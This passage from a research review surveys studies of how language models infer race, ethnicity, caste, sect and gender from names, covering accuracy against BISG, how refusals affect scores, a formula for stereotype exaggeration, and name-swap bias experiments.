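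The low scores are partly due to the names themselves. Dasanaike built a table of surnames and sects from the file's 3.7 million voters and ran BISG with it, leaving out each voter when estimating that voter's sect. Given the same regions as the models, BISG scored about 63%, and Gemini did slightly better without any table. BISG was stronger on Greek Catholics and the Druze, who are concentrated in certain areas, so Gemini probably did not use all the information about place.

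The wording of the categories may matter too. In January, Dasanaike reported that Gemini recognised only 12.2% of the sect now called Greek Catholic. That paper calls it "Roman Catholic", which is a literal translation of the Arabic name but refers to a different church in English. If the prompt used the same words, the later improvement may come from a clearer label rather than a change in what the model had learned about the names.

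Memorisation of the Lebanese voter file is harder to rule out than the October paper suggests. The paper describes the file as not readily available online, but Chasalow and colleagues describe theirs as scraped from government records, so a copy may have been on the web when developers collected training text.

In India, Gemini correctly identified whether members of parliament belonged to the Scheduled Castes or the Scheduled Tribes in 99.2% of 131 cases. This is weak evidence that it knows which groups bear a name, because these are public figures whose biographies usually give their constituencies. Tests on land records and village council heads are more informative. They use four categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. Gemini scored 75.3% on landowners in Bihar and 57.7% on village heads in Rajasthan, compared with 25% for random guessing.

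Dasanaike attributes the difference to naming customs. Many people in Bihar have a surname that indicates their caste, such as Paswan or Dusadh, and Gemini recognised 93.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners there. In Rajasthan, where such surnames are less consistent, it recognised 56.0% of the Scheduled Caste village heads. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 51.7% in Bihar and 27.3% in Rajasthan, barely better than guessing. A good result in one region therefore may not hold for another region or model.

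Dasanaike compared three models across eight American, Lebanese and Indian datasets. The models agreed with one another most often on the datasets where they were most accurate (rank correlation 0.98). This fits the idea that accuracy depends mainly on how much the names reveal, although models trained on similar text could also make the same mistakes.

### Small models trained on a large model's labels

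Running a large model on millions of names is expensive, so Dasanaike had Gemini label 1,200 Florida voters by race and fine-tuned small open models on those labels. For comparison, Dasanaike also fine-tuned the same models on the voters' self-reported race. The table gives each model's accuracy on 300 other voters, on whom Gemini was 83.3% accurate.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Gemini's labels | After true labels |
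|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 79.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.3 | 75.7 | 76.0 |

The source of the labels made little difference. Gemini's labels gave the better result in eight of twelve comparisons across Florida, North Carolina and Lebanon, including comparisons that used a simple classifier that works on numerical representations of the names. The average difference was about two points, which could be due to chance in tests of 200 or 300 people.

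This supports the prediction that human labels add little once a capable model is available. It is also evidence that high accuracy doesn't require recall, because the small models learned from labels for one set of people and did well on another. Most of what they learned must therefore apply to names in general, and they probably knew much of it before fine-tuning. The smallest model initially scored 7.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. Fine-tuning may have mainly taught it how to respond.

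The result doesn't show that Gemini's labels are as accurate as the true ones, because the comparison can't detect an exaggerated association between a name and a race. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain name are White and 40% are Black. The true labels reflect those proportions, while a model that works only from the name will label everyone White. A small model trained on either set learns to answer "White" for that name, so it gets the same score.

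### Names that models decline to label

Some models refuse to guess a person's race, and how researchers count these refusals can greatly change the measured accuracy. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o gave no valid answer for 1,842 of 2,000 Florida voters. Dasanaike counted these as errors, so GPT-4o's accuracy was 7.2%, compared with 74.9% under the standard prompt. Leaving refusals out can instead overstate accuracy, because a model can then score well by answering only easy questions.

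Pipal and colleagues used three datasets: 10,000 Chinese given names in Roman letters, 19,998 North Carolina voters, and 300 authors cited in political science journals. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B alongside seven older tools. The prompt allowed the answer "Unknown". The table gives percentages for the 17,998 voters who identified as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

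| Method | Voters labelled | Correct among labelled | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7 | 78.6 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| BISG with neighbourhood data | 99.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| pyethnicity | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

On the half of voters whom Haiku labelled, it was right 89.3% of the time, and pyethnicity, a neural classifier trained on voter files, was right 90.0% of the time. Haiku's apparent lead of more than ten points comes from scoring Haiku only on those voters. When pyethnicity labelled only the half of voters for whom its confidence was highest, its accuracy was 94.1%.

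Haiku left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters unlabelled, compared with 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so their names give the least information about race or ethnicity. Pyethnicity, which labels everyone, was right about only 66.6% of the voters Haiku skipped.

Some of the missing answers are outright refusals, which depend on how the request sounds. Adding the voter's county makes the name more informative, yet it reduced the share that Haiku labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the county makes the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

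Others probably reflect real uncertainty. In a trial with 200 voters, telling Haiku that the labels were for aggregate research raised the share of voters it labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on those voters fell from 80% to 61%. If its earlier answers stayed the same, about 20 of the 64 additional labels were right, which is little better than guessing.

Missing answers can distort research even when the labels are accurate. The White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters, but the gap calculated from Haiku's labels was 6.0 years too large. Most of the error arose because the Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older than average.

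Selective answering doesn't explain the 83.8% in Florida, because Dasanaike's standard prompt had no "Unknown" option and Gemini always gave one of the listed categories. Pipal and colleagues may have found lower scores for language models partly because they used older or smaller ones. Their prompt also described everyone as an academic author, including voters. That description could have led models to answer "Black" less often, since Black Americans are underrepresented among academics. Pyethnicity may also have had an advantage if its training files included North Carolina.

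On the political science authors, pyethnicity fell to 71.0%, while Haiku scored 89.5% and Gemini 88.7% on the authors they labelled. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases. When the results were weighted to represent all cited authors, Haiku scored 94.3% and a surname-only version of BISG scored 94.6%, each on about two thirds of the authors.

The Chinese names are the clearest evidence that the models aren't recalling particular people, because the test uses given names without surnames, which don't identify anyone. The correct answer for each name is its more common gender in the records of about 30 million shareholders. Gemini labelled only 28.4% of the names but was right on 87.7% of those. Genderize.io, a service that looks names up in a frequency table, labelled 79.3% and was right on 70.4% of those. On the 2,308 names that both labelled, Gemini was right on 87.7% and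 Genderize.io on 80.9%. Haiku labelled 8.2% of the names and was as accurate as Genderize.io on the ones they both labelled.

Gemini labelled 36.8% of the names where more than 80% of bearers share a gender, but only 19.2% of those with a nearly even split. Haiku labelled 11.5% and 4.8%. Both models therefore have some information about how ambiguous a name is, as well as which gender is more common. They use it very cautiously, leaving most of the clear names unlabelled too.

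## Whether models overstate what a name indicates

A model can link a name to the right group and still overstate how strongly the name indicates that group. Accuracy scores miss this error because the model gives the same label whether it puts the probability at 60% or 95%. But exaggeration is one of the few signs of stereotyping that researchers can measure directly, by comparing the model's estimate of how many people with the name belong to the group with the share in the records.

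### A formula for exaggeration

In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) trace such errors to what comes to mind first. They build on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that a trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. People think of Floridians as old because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of residents over 65. Only about 17% of Floridians are that old, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. The belief has a "kernel of truth" because it gets the direction of the difference right, but it overstates the size.

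The same model works for names if the "group" is everyone with a certain name and the "trait" is their ethnicity. In the most convenient version, the believed share of ethnicity *g* among people with name *n* is

$$\text{believed}(g \mid n) = \frac{P(g \mid n)\left(\dfrac{P(g \mid n)}{P(g \mid \text{others})}\right)^{\theta}}{\sum_{g'} P(g' \mid n)\left(\dfrac{P(g' \mid n)}{P(g' \mid \text{others})}\right)^{\theta}}.$$

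Here P(g | n) is the true share of people with name n who have ethnicity g, and P(g | others) is the share in a comparison population. Their ratio measures how distinctive the ethnicity is of people with that name, and θ sets how much that distinctiveness inflates the belief. When θ = 0, the belief equals the true share.

In an invented example, 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White, while the comparison population is 15% Black and 85% White. The ratios of surname share to population share are 0.60/0.15 = 4 for Black and 0.40/0.85 ≈ 0.47 for White. With θ = 0.5, we take their square roots, 2 and about 0.69. Multiplying the surname shares by these roots gives 0.60 × 2 = 1.20 and 0.40 × 0.69 ≈ 0.27, so the believed Black share is 1.20/1.47, or about 81%.

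We can also think of θ as the number of extra times the believer counts the name as evidence, so at θ = 1 the name counts twice. Double counting can happen without prejudice. Pipal and colleagues combined language models' answers with BISG probabilities as if the two were independent, although both draw on the surname, and the combined probabilities were overconfident.

The formula also helps in choosing which names to test. Garcia is a poor choice because θ = 0.5 raises its believed Hispanic share only to about 98%, from an actual share of 91%. Exaggeration is much easier to detect with names that two groups share. If the invented surname were 40% Black instead of 60%, the same θ would give a believed Black share of 56%, and the label would change from "White" to "Black". Exaggeration therefore lowers accuracy mainly on names whose bearers include a distinctive minority.

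The believed share also depends on the comparison population. If the believer compares the original surname with a city that is 80% Black, White becomes the distinctive ethnicity and the believed Black share falls to 48%, although the true share among the surname's bearers is still 60%. Bordalo and colleagues found this kind of dependence in a laboratory experiment with groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' estimates for the target group shifted towards whatever now distinguished it. A researcher could test a language model similarly by mentioning different sets of other surnames and then asking for the national make-up of one surname, which is the same whichever set came first.

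### Errors that resemble exaggeration

Several other errors also produce wrong shares, but only some push in the same direction. A model may default to the largest group when it is unsure. It may ignore base rates and treat all groups as equally large. Or the prompt may force it to give each person one label, which turns a 60% share into 100% even if the model knows the correct share. The table applies each error to three invented surnames, with the same comparison population as before. The column for defaulting assumes the model halves the odds of "Black".

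| True Black share | Exaggeration (θ = 0.5) | Ignoring base rates | Defaulting to White | One label per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| 15% | 15% | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 60% | 81% | 89% | 43% | 100% |

For the surname with 60% Black bearers, defaulting lowers the estimate and exaggeration raises it. For the surname with 5% Black bearers, the two effects can't be distinguished. The middle row is the most useful because its surname has the same make-up as the comparison population, so it isn't distinctive of any group and exaggeration doesn't change the estimate.

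If models gave percentages for many surnames, a researcher could separate the errors on a graph. For each surname, the researcher would plot the log odds of "Black" (the logarithm of the Black share divided by the White share) from the model's percentages against the log odds from recorded ones. Exaggeration makes the line steeper, with a slope of 1 + θ. Ignoring base rates moves the whole line up, and a uniform default to White moves it down, without changing the slope. The Census Bureau's tables contain more than enough surnames for this, but neither Dasanaike nor Pipal and colleagues asked the models for percentages. The existing evidence therefore comes from labels and from the probabilities that some models assign to their own words.

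### What forced answers do on their own

Forcing a single label on each person can make predictions look badly biased even when they come from census shares rather than stereotypes. Pipal and colleagues ran BISG software with surnames only, so that it relied on census shares, and labelled each North Carolina voter with the most likely group. This labelled 82.0% of Black voters White and only 5.5% of the sample Black, when the true figure was 25%. Adding up the software's probabilities instead gave about 15%. Much of the remaining shortfall probably arises because the sample has a larger Black share than the national population used to calculate the census shares.

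Labels that overstate what each name indicates can also *understate* the differences between groups. Chasalow and colleagues derive this for two groups and a classifier that knows the true probabilities. If people's outcomes don't depend on their names within each group and place, then within one place

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - e_0 - e_1),$$

where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the shares of wrong labels among the people assigned to each group. If 20% of those labelled Black are White and 20% of those labelled White are Black, the measured gap is only 60% of the real one. The mislabelled people pull the two averages together.

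Pipal and colleagues observed the same effect in party registration. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Every tool's labels understated this gap, by between 36% and 65%. A language model may therefore still exaggerate what a name indicates even if its labels shrink group differences, because the shrinkage comes from forcing the model to give an answer.

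Letting a model answer "Unknown" reduces the pressure to guess, but the wording of the question can restore it. In a trial with 200 Chinese given names, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned a gender to 8% of them under the standard prompt and got 94% of those right. When asked which gender each name is more commonly associated with, it labelled every name and got 55% right. Some of the difficulty comes from the names themselves, since always picking the more common gender would be right for only about 55.5% of the people with the most ambiguous names in the main sample.

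### What the models' labels show

Dasanaike reports how many members of each racial group a method finds, and a combined score (F1) that also penalises false alarms. Together they imply how often the method used each label. The table gives these rates for the balanced Florida sample, where each group is 25% of voters. The language models had full names and counties, and BISG had surnames and counties. Figures are percentages of all voters, and the rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding and answers outside the four groups.

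| Method | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 30 | 24 | 27 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 21 | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 14 | 30 | 13 |
| BISG | 42 | 15 | 30 | 12 |

All three language models use "White" too often for this balanced sample, but BISG, whose surname shares come from the census, does so even more. BISG makes this error because it uses real population shares, which the sample doesn't match. A language model that had learned those shares would make the same error, so overusing "White" is not necessarily a sign of defaulting to the largest group.

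All six models saw the same names and had to pick one label, so the forced choice can't explain why the share of Black voters they recognised ranged from 48.9% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 81.7% (Gemini). The low scores fit a default to White, or a failure to use the information in first names. They don't fit an exaggerated link between certain names and being Black, which would have led the models to label too many people Black.

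There is also little sign that the models label too many people as Asian. Of the 7,500 Florida voters who weren't Asian, Gemini labelled only about two dozen Asian. It could still overstate what a few surnames shared by Asian and non-Asian people, such as Lee, indicate, but it doesn't do so for names in general.

The best hint of exaggeration comes from North Carolina, where Gemini gave 15.6% of White voters some other label, compared with 7.1% for BISG with full names. It also correctly identified more of the Black voters, 80.0% against 65.2%. Gemini may be overstating what distinctive names indicate, or it may be giving too little weight to the size of the White population. Either error would move White voters with unusual names into other groups, so the labels alone can't show which is responsible.

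GPT-5.4 mini is the clearest case of defaulting. With reasoning set to high, it labelled 91% of a balanced sample White. Only a quarter of the voters were White, so its accuracy could have been at most about 34%, and it was about 33%. With reasoning off, its accuracy was 73%, so it evidently had information about names that it didn't use with reasoning set to high. Being forced to choose a label can't explain the 91% either, since BISG also had to choose and labelled 42% White.

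Dasanaike had five models assign people on national voter rolls outside the United States to groups, then compared each group's share of the labels with its census share. The Baganda are Uganda's largest people and make up 16.5% of the population, but they received between 19.8% (GPT-4o) and 31.9% (GLM-5-Turbo) of the labels. In Nepal, the Chhetri make up 16.6% of the population and received between 17.8% and 49.8%. Dasanaike attributes the Ugandan result to the models assigning ambiguous names to the largest groups.

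A perfectly informed model would do some of this too. If 40% of the people with a name are Baganda and the rest belong to several smaller peoples, "Baganda" is the best single answer for everyone with that name. The Ugandan totals could therefore result from either forced answers or defaulting. GLM-5-Turbo's 49.8% for the Chhetri is so far above the other models' figures that defaulting, or ignorance of Nepali names, must contribute. Exaggeration is a poor explanation because it would inflate the totals for small groups with distinctive names, and the totals for most of Uganda's smaller peoples were close to the census.

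The totals for Sikhs do suggest exaggeration. Sikhs are 1.7% of India's population, and all five models put their share higher, at 2.2% to 3.6%. Many Sikhs are called Singh, but so are many Hindus, and a model that treats the name as a sure sign of Sikhism would produce this excess. Forcing the models to choose an answer could also produce it in states where most Singhs are Sikh. The excess is also small enough that it may only reflect a difference between the voter rolls and the census population.

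### What their probabilities show

Some models provide the probability they assign to each possible next word. Dasanaike used these probabilities to measure GPT-4o's calibration on Florida voters. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar probabilities, between the probability assigned and the share of answers that are correct. If a model assigns 90% probability to every answer and 74% are correct, the error is 0.16. GPT-4o's probabilities were too high, with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for BISG.

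Exaggeration would make a model overconfident, but GPT-4o's figure is an average, so we can't tell from it which groups the model assigns too much probability. Too much confidence that people named Lee are Asian would be exaggeration, while too much confidence that people named Washington are White would be defaulting. A model's probabilities for its next word may also be too high for reasons unrelated to names, such as training that rewards definite answers. Part of BISG's own error may come from being scored on a balanced sample, so if anything the comparison makes GPT-4o look better than it should.

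GPT-4o was nevertheless better than BISG at *ranking* voters by how likely they were to belong to a group. Its average precision, which is 1 when every member of the group ranks above everyone else, was 0.90 for Black voters in Florida, compared with 0.77 for standard BISG, which did not use first names. With two groups, the exaggeration formula stretches the probabilities without changing their order, so a model can rank names correctly and still overstate what each one indicates. Researchers can correct this error fairly easily if they have a sample of people whose group they know.

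Low calibration error doesn't prove that a model avoids overstating what names indicate. Dasanaike trained a simple classifier on labels from a language model, and the classifier's calibration error was only 0.03. Yet estimates based on its probabilities missed the differences in party registration between White voters and other groups by 24.5 points on average. When a study averages over everyone with the same stated probability, overstatement for some names can cancel understatement for others.

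### An early result from word associations

The idea that text contains both accurate information and prejudice about names predates chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, 2017) studied word vectors, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. It measured whether each name's vector was closer to those of words such as "she" and "woman" or to those of words such as "he" and "man". For names that both sexes use, this score correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 US census. For occupations, the correlation with the share of women workers was 0.90.

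In the same vectors, names typical of White Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans were, an association that nothing in a census supports. So a program that only tracks which words occur together can learn both real frequencies and prejudices from the same text.

These correlations are evidence of a kernel of truth, but they can't be used to detect exaggeration. As with beliefs about graduation rates, a correlation stays the same if every difference doubles. Word vectors also give scores rather than percentages, so their output can't be compared directly with the true percentages. Language models can give percentages, which makes a sharper test possible.

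### Popular belief against official records

When popular belief about a name matches the records, a model relying on accurate stereotypes would give the same answer as one relying on good knowledge, so the most direct test uses names for which belief and records differ. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) contains a related proposal for personality traits: if models reproduce stereotypes, they should be more accurate where human stereotypes are more accurate.

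For names, the researcher would take the recorded share of each name's bearers who belong to a group, ask a sample of people to estimate it, and keep the names for which the two figures are far apart. The researcher would then ask the model for the same percentage. Suppose the recorded share is 60%, people estimate 85% on average, and the model answers 80%. The model's answer is four-fifths of the way from the recorded share to the popular estimate. The set has to include names whose shares people underestimate as well as those they overestimate, because otherwise a model that always answers too high would appear to follow popular belief.

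The researcher should also have the model label individuals. Census tables are on the web, so a model may repeat the official figure when asked for a statistic but still rely on a looser association when it labels a person.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, made this three-way comparison for American political parties. They took ten questions from a national election survey, on topics such as health insurance, in which Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale. They compared those positions with where other answers, from people and from six models, placed the two parties. To measure exaggeration they used another equation from Bordalo and colleagues:

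$$\text{believed Republican mean} = (1+\gamma)\,\text{true Republican mean} - \gamma\,\text{true Democratic mean}.$$

The measure of exaggeration, γ, was 0.44 for people and 0.89 for GPT-4. If Republicans actually average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3, those values give believed Republican averages of about 5.9 and 6.8. The other five models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, so every model exaggerated more than people did. The values varied widely from question to question, and all six models are now old. Adding a warning about this kind of error to the prompt lowered a second measure of exaggeration for five of the six models.

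The result makes exaggeration about names plausible, but it concerns party positions, which people argue about constantly and often in caricature. Text about people called Garcia mostly mentions the name in passing. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that compares the attributes a language model infers from names with both popular belief and official records.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis asked Americans which race they associated with various first names. Fewer people associated names that highly educated Black mothers often choose, such as Jalen and Nia, with Black people than names more common among less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. If birth records show that most children named Jalen are Black, a model that relies on those records should estimate a higher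 probability that someone named Jalen is Black than a model that relies on popular belief.

Perceived class offers a second test. Charles Crabtree and co-authors have studied the social class that people infer from names, and Gaddis reports the education of the mothers who chose them. A name that sounds poor to most people but that educated mothers often choose would show whether a model's inference is closer to people's impressions or to the mothers' actual education. Race and class are hard to separate here, though. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) chose names to convey race in *AgentFairBench* and found that impressions of social class followed the intended race.

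The published data are also coarse. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) notes that Gaddis gives perceived race only in bar charts, and mothers' education only as a quartile within each race. These data are enough to choose promising names but too imprecise to estimate θ, so researchers would need a new survey that asks for percentages.

Existing lists of "Black" and "White" names can supply candidates. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares three lists and finds that no name appears in all three for any combination of race and sex. That doesn't prove belief and records disagree, because each list includes only a small selection of names. But Rosevelt, from one list of Black men's names, looks promising because it may remind many people of two White presidents. If a survey confirmed that people think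 most Rosevelts are White, and most are Black according to the records, a model's answer would indicate whether it had learned the belief or the records.

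## Whether the name still matters once the facts are given

A model may know that most people called Li Wei are Chinese and still misjudge a particular Li Wei if it keeps relying on the name after learning that this one is Russian. Researchers can check for this in two ways. In a *contradiction test*, the prompt includes a fact that conflicts with the name, such as a birthplace, a citizenship or the person's own description. If the model was using the name only as evidence, its answer should match the fact. In a *stated-attribute test*, the prompt states the attribute, only the name varies, and the question is about something else, such as competence or character. If a text describes two people as Korean American and the model considers one of them more intelligent, a guess about their ethnicity can't explain the difference.

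### When the context contradicts the name

How much a stated fact should change a model's answer depends on the question. If a man called Kenji Tanaka says he was born in Lima and is a Peruvian citizen, that settles his nationality, but his ancestry is still probably Japanese. A model gives the fact too little weight if it still lists his nationality as Japanese, and too much if it no longer considers Japanese ancestry likely.

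*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) ran a simple contradiction test on 14 open-weight models in 13 languages. One prompt said that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B answered that neither does, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. Five of the smaller models, including Mistral-7B, did poorly in several languages.

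In Mistral-7B's reply, a name clearly overrode a stated fact, even though the two didn't conflict, since people with Chinese names can live in Russia. But the error rates don't show how often this happened. Aggarwal and colleagues avoided pairing any name with its usual country, so a model that was just bad at reading Swahili would also have failed. A control set with Li Wei in China and Sergey in Russia would separate the two problems, because reading errors would occur in both sets.

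The same study prompted models with the statement that George Washington lives in India, and Llama-3-70B corrected it. The model used stored facts about the president rather than associations with his name. Similarly, a model that has learned that Santokh Singh Matharu is Kenyan is right to reject a false claim about him. Contradiction tests therefore need ordinary names and believable facts.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested self-descriptions that conflicted with conversation topics rather than names. They simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open-weight models. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or socio-economic status. These users then asked for advice six times, either on neutral topics such as bread or on topics stereotypically linked to a different group. For example, one man asked about clothing design.

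The neutral conversations show how much a model loses track of a user's self-description even when the topics don't clash with it. By the end of these conversations, Gemma 2 9B still ranked the user's stated gender as the most likely in only 69% of cases. For socio-economic status, the figure was at least 99% for all three models. When the topics did clash with the self-description, all three made assumptions about gender that contradicted what the user had said. The same design would work for names if users introduced themselves with a name that didn't match their stated group.

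The evidence on names and gender is thinner. *MISGENDERED* (2023) tested early models on stated pronouns and reports 34.2% accuracy for gender-neutral pronouns and 7.7% for newer ones such as "xe", but unfamiliar pronouns are hard for models whatever the name. In an example from *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a model told that Elizabeth uses "he" and "him" still wrote that Elizabeth was a girl, though one example doesn't show how common the error is. In *ProText* (2026), which used longer texts, models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time if the text contained gendered pronouns. If it didn't, they often added "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, so in this study stereotypes mattered mainly when the facts were missing.

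Contradiction tests can also target traits. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes two people and asks, for instance, which of them was arrested. In the ambiguous version the text doesn't settle the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that does settle it. According to *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), a model that doesn't update its answer after clear information is relying on stereotypes. This follows only if its errors lean towards the stereotype, since a careless reader would make errors in both directions. BBQ's bias score measures that lean:

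$$\text{bias} = \frac{2\,n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1,$$

where n_named counts the answers that pick one of the two people and n_stereotyped counts those that fit the stereotype. For the ambiguous version, researchers multiply the score by the error rate. If a model picks someone in 20% of ambiguous cases, and 70% of its picks fit the stereotype, the score is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%.

In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) replaced BBQ's nationality labels with first names, ten for each of 68 nationalities. For example, a question about whether an Indian or an Iraqi family's home smells became a question about Santhosh's home and Hussein's. On the ambiguous questions with names, Claude Haiku had the worst bias score, 9%, compared with 3.5% for the larger Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o's error rate with names was 68% of its rate with labels. The error rate counts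 every answer other than "unknown", so it includes both stereotyped guesses and other guesses.

### Changing only the name

Experiments that change only the name come from research on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 fictitious CVs, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Several studies have applied the method to language models. Most don't state the person's ethnicity, which makes them weaker than a stated-attribute test. They can show that a name changes a judgement, but not whether it does so by suggesting an ethnicity, a social class or something else.

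The largest is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg had 19 models judge 211 short self-introductions, such as one in which the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. The speaker's first name came from a list of 200, with 40 each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. Each comparison paired a White name with another name of the same gender, in otherwise identical texts. The study collected about four million answers.

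The table gives some of the gaps in "yes" answers, in percentage points relative to White names.

| Names | Judgement | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 | 12 |
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 | 1 |
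| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |

Of 2,964 tests, 116 (3.9%) were significant after a correction that should keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results. Most gaps were small. For comparison, the same models classified a text as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often when Törnberg rewrote it in African American Vernacular English.

The agreement between models is more striking than the size of the gaps, but their results aren't independent. The models learned from similar text and judged the same 200 names, so a quirk in the list would affect all of them. Törnberg also chose the names that a language-processing model linked most distinctively to each group, so the list contains typical names rather than a sample of real people's names. The models had to answer "yes" if a statement was more likely than not, so the gaps show how often a name pushed an answer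 past that threshold, not how far the model's estimate moved.

Several results also contradict familiar stereotypes. All 19 models rated people with Asian names as less self-disciplined, and 18 rated people with Arab names as less angry. Törnberg suggests that the advantage in hireability arose because training against hiring discrimination overcorrected. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

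Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, studied what four open-weight models assume about a user from the user's name. They took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, 900 in all, and put each into a prompt as the user's name, with questions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and it agreed with human judges 95% of the time. Pawar and colleagues then subtracted the rate at which answers favoured that culture without a name from the rate with one. This corrects for the models' default preference for Japanese and Indian suggestions.

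Adding a Korean or Russian name raised the share of Llama's answers that favoured the matching culture by about 40 to 50 percentage points. On clothing, the average share across models and cultures rose from 7.1% to 12.1%. For Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models gave fewer matching suggestions than with no name. Pawar and colleagues suspect that the models haven't learned strong associations for these names. But many first names in these countries are common elsewhere, so a well-informed model should also draw only weak inferences from them.

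A model that suggests Korean food because of a user's name is guessing the user's taste from their probable ancestry. The guess doesn't imply anything bad about the user, but it may be wrong for someone who grew up in Dublin. Pawar and colleagues didn't include contradicting facts like this, so their results show that models make these assumptions but not whether they would drop them.

In *Name of Thrones*, a study of status, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) combined first names and surnames into 45,000 full names. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each student's maths scores and chance of becoming a CEO, and to suggest hourly pay for a research assistant. The prompts contained no other information about the student. The table gives the results for boys.

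| Names | School maths score | Maths competition score | Suggested hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | 135 | $20.40 |
| Indian | 85.6 | 128 | $20.10 |
| White | 84.7 | 133 | $20.10 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | 122 | $18.50 |
| Thai | 79.2 | 113 | $17.90 |

Girls' predicted school scores were 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than boys', but their suggested pay was up to 50 cents lower. Thai and Hispanic students had the lowest predicted chances of becoming a CEO.

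The maths predictions could partly reflect real differences between groups' average scores, and a model given only a name has little else to base a prediction on. The pay figures are recommendations for the same job, so even accurate group averages wouldn't by themselves justify the differences. The gap sizes are also unstable. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the predicted gap between Chinese and Thai boys in the competition was 9.5 points instead of 22.

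### What else the name reveals

The main objection to these experiments is that a name indicates more than ethnicity. Names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest age. Parents' choices vary with education and income, so names suggest class. A Western first name with a Thai surname may suggest that the family emigrated some time ago. So even if a prompt states the person's ethnicity, any remaining effect of the name could come from this other information.

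A name adds nothing about a trait, once we have the facts, only if

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{name}, \text{facts}) = P(\text{trait} \mid \text{facts}).$$

For some traits, records about people can show whether this holds. Poverty rates in the United States are higher among Hispanic people than White people, so a slightly higher rate of "poor" for Hispanic names may be informative when the text says nothing about money. There are no comparable records of who gossips. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the proportions in models' answers about social class with real ones and found that most differed significantly.

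In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small models that run on a local computer fill the blank in 30 sentences with one of two first names. Half of the comparisons paired popular names of the same gender from the 1980s and the 2010s, which suggest different ages. The other half paired a male and a female name from the same decade. The abstract gives the number of models as six, but the results cover five, with 60,000 answers from each.

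Four of the five models favoured the older names, and all five favoured female ones. Bhetwal and colleagues also report a general preference for White names, but their statistical model shows it in only three of the five language models. The order of the names had the largest effect. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first option were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so this effect doesn't benefit either kind of name, but it shows that many answers had little to do with the names.

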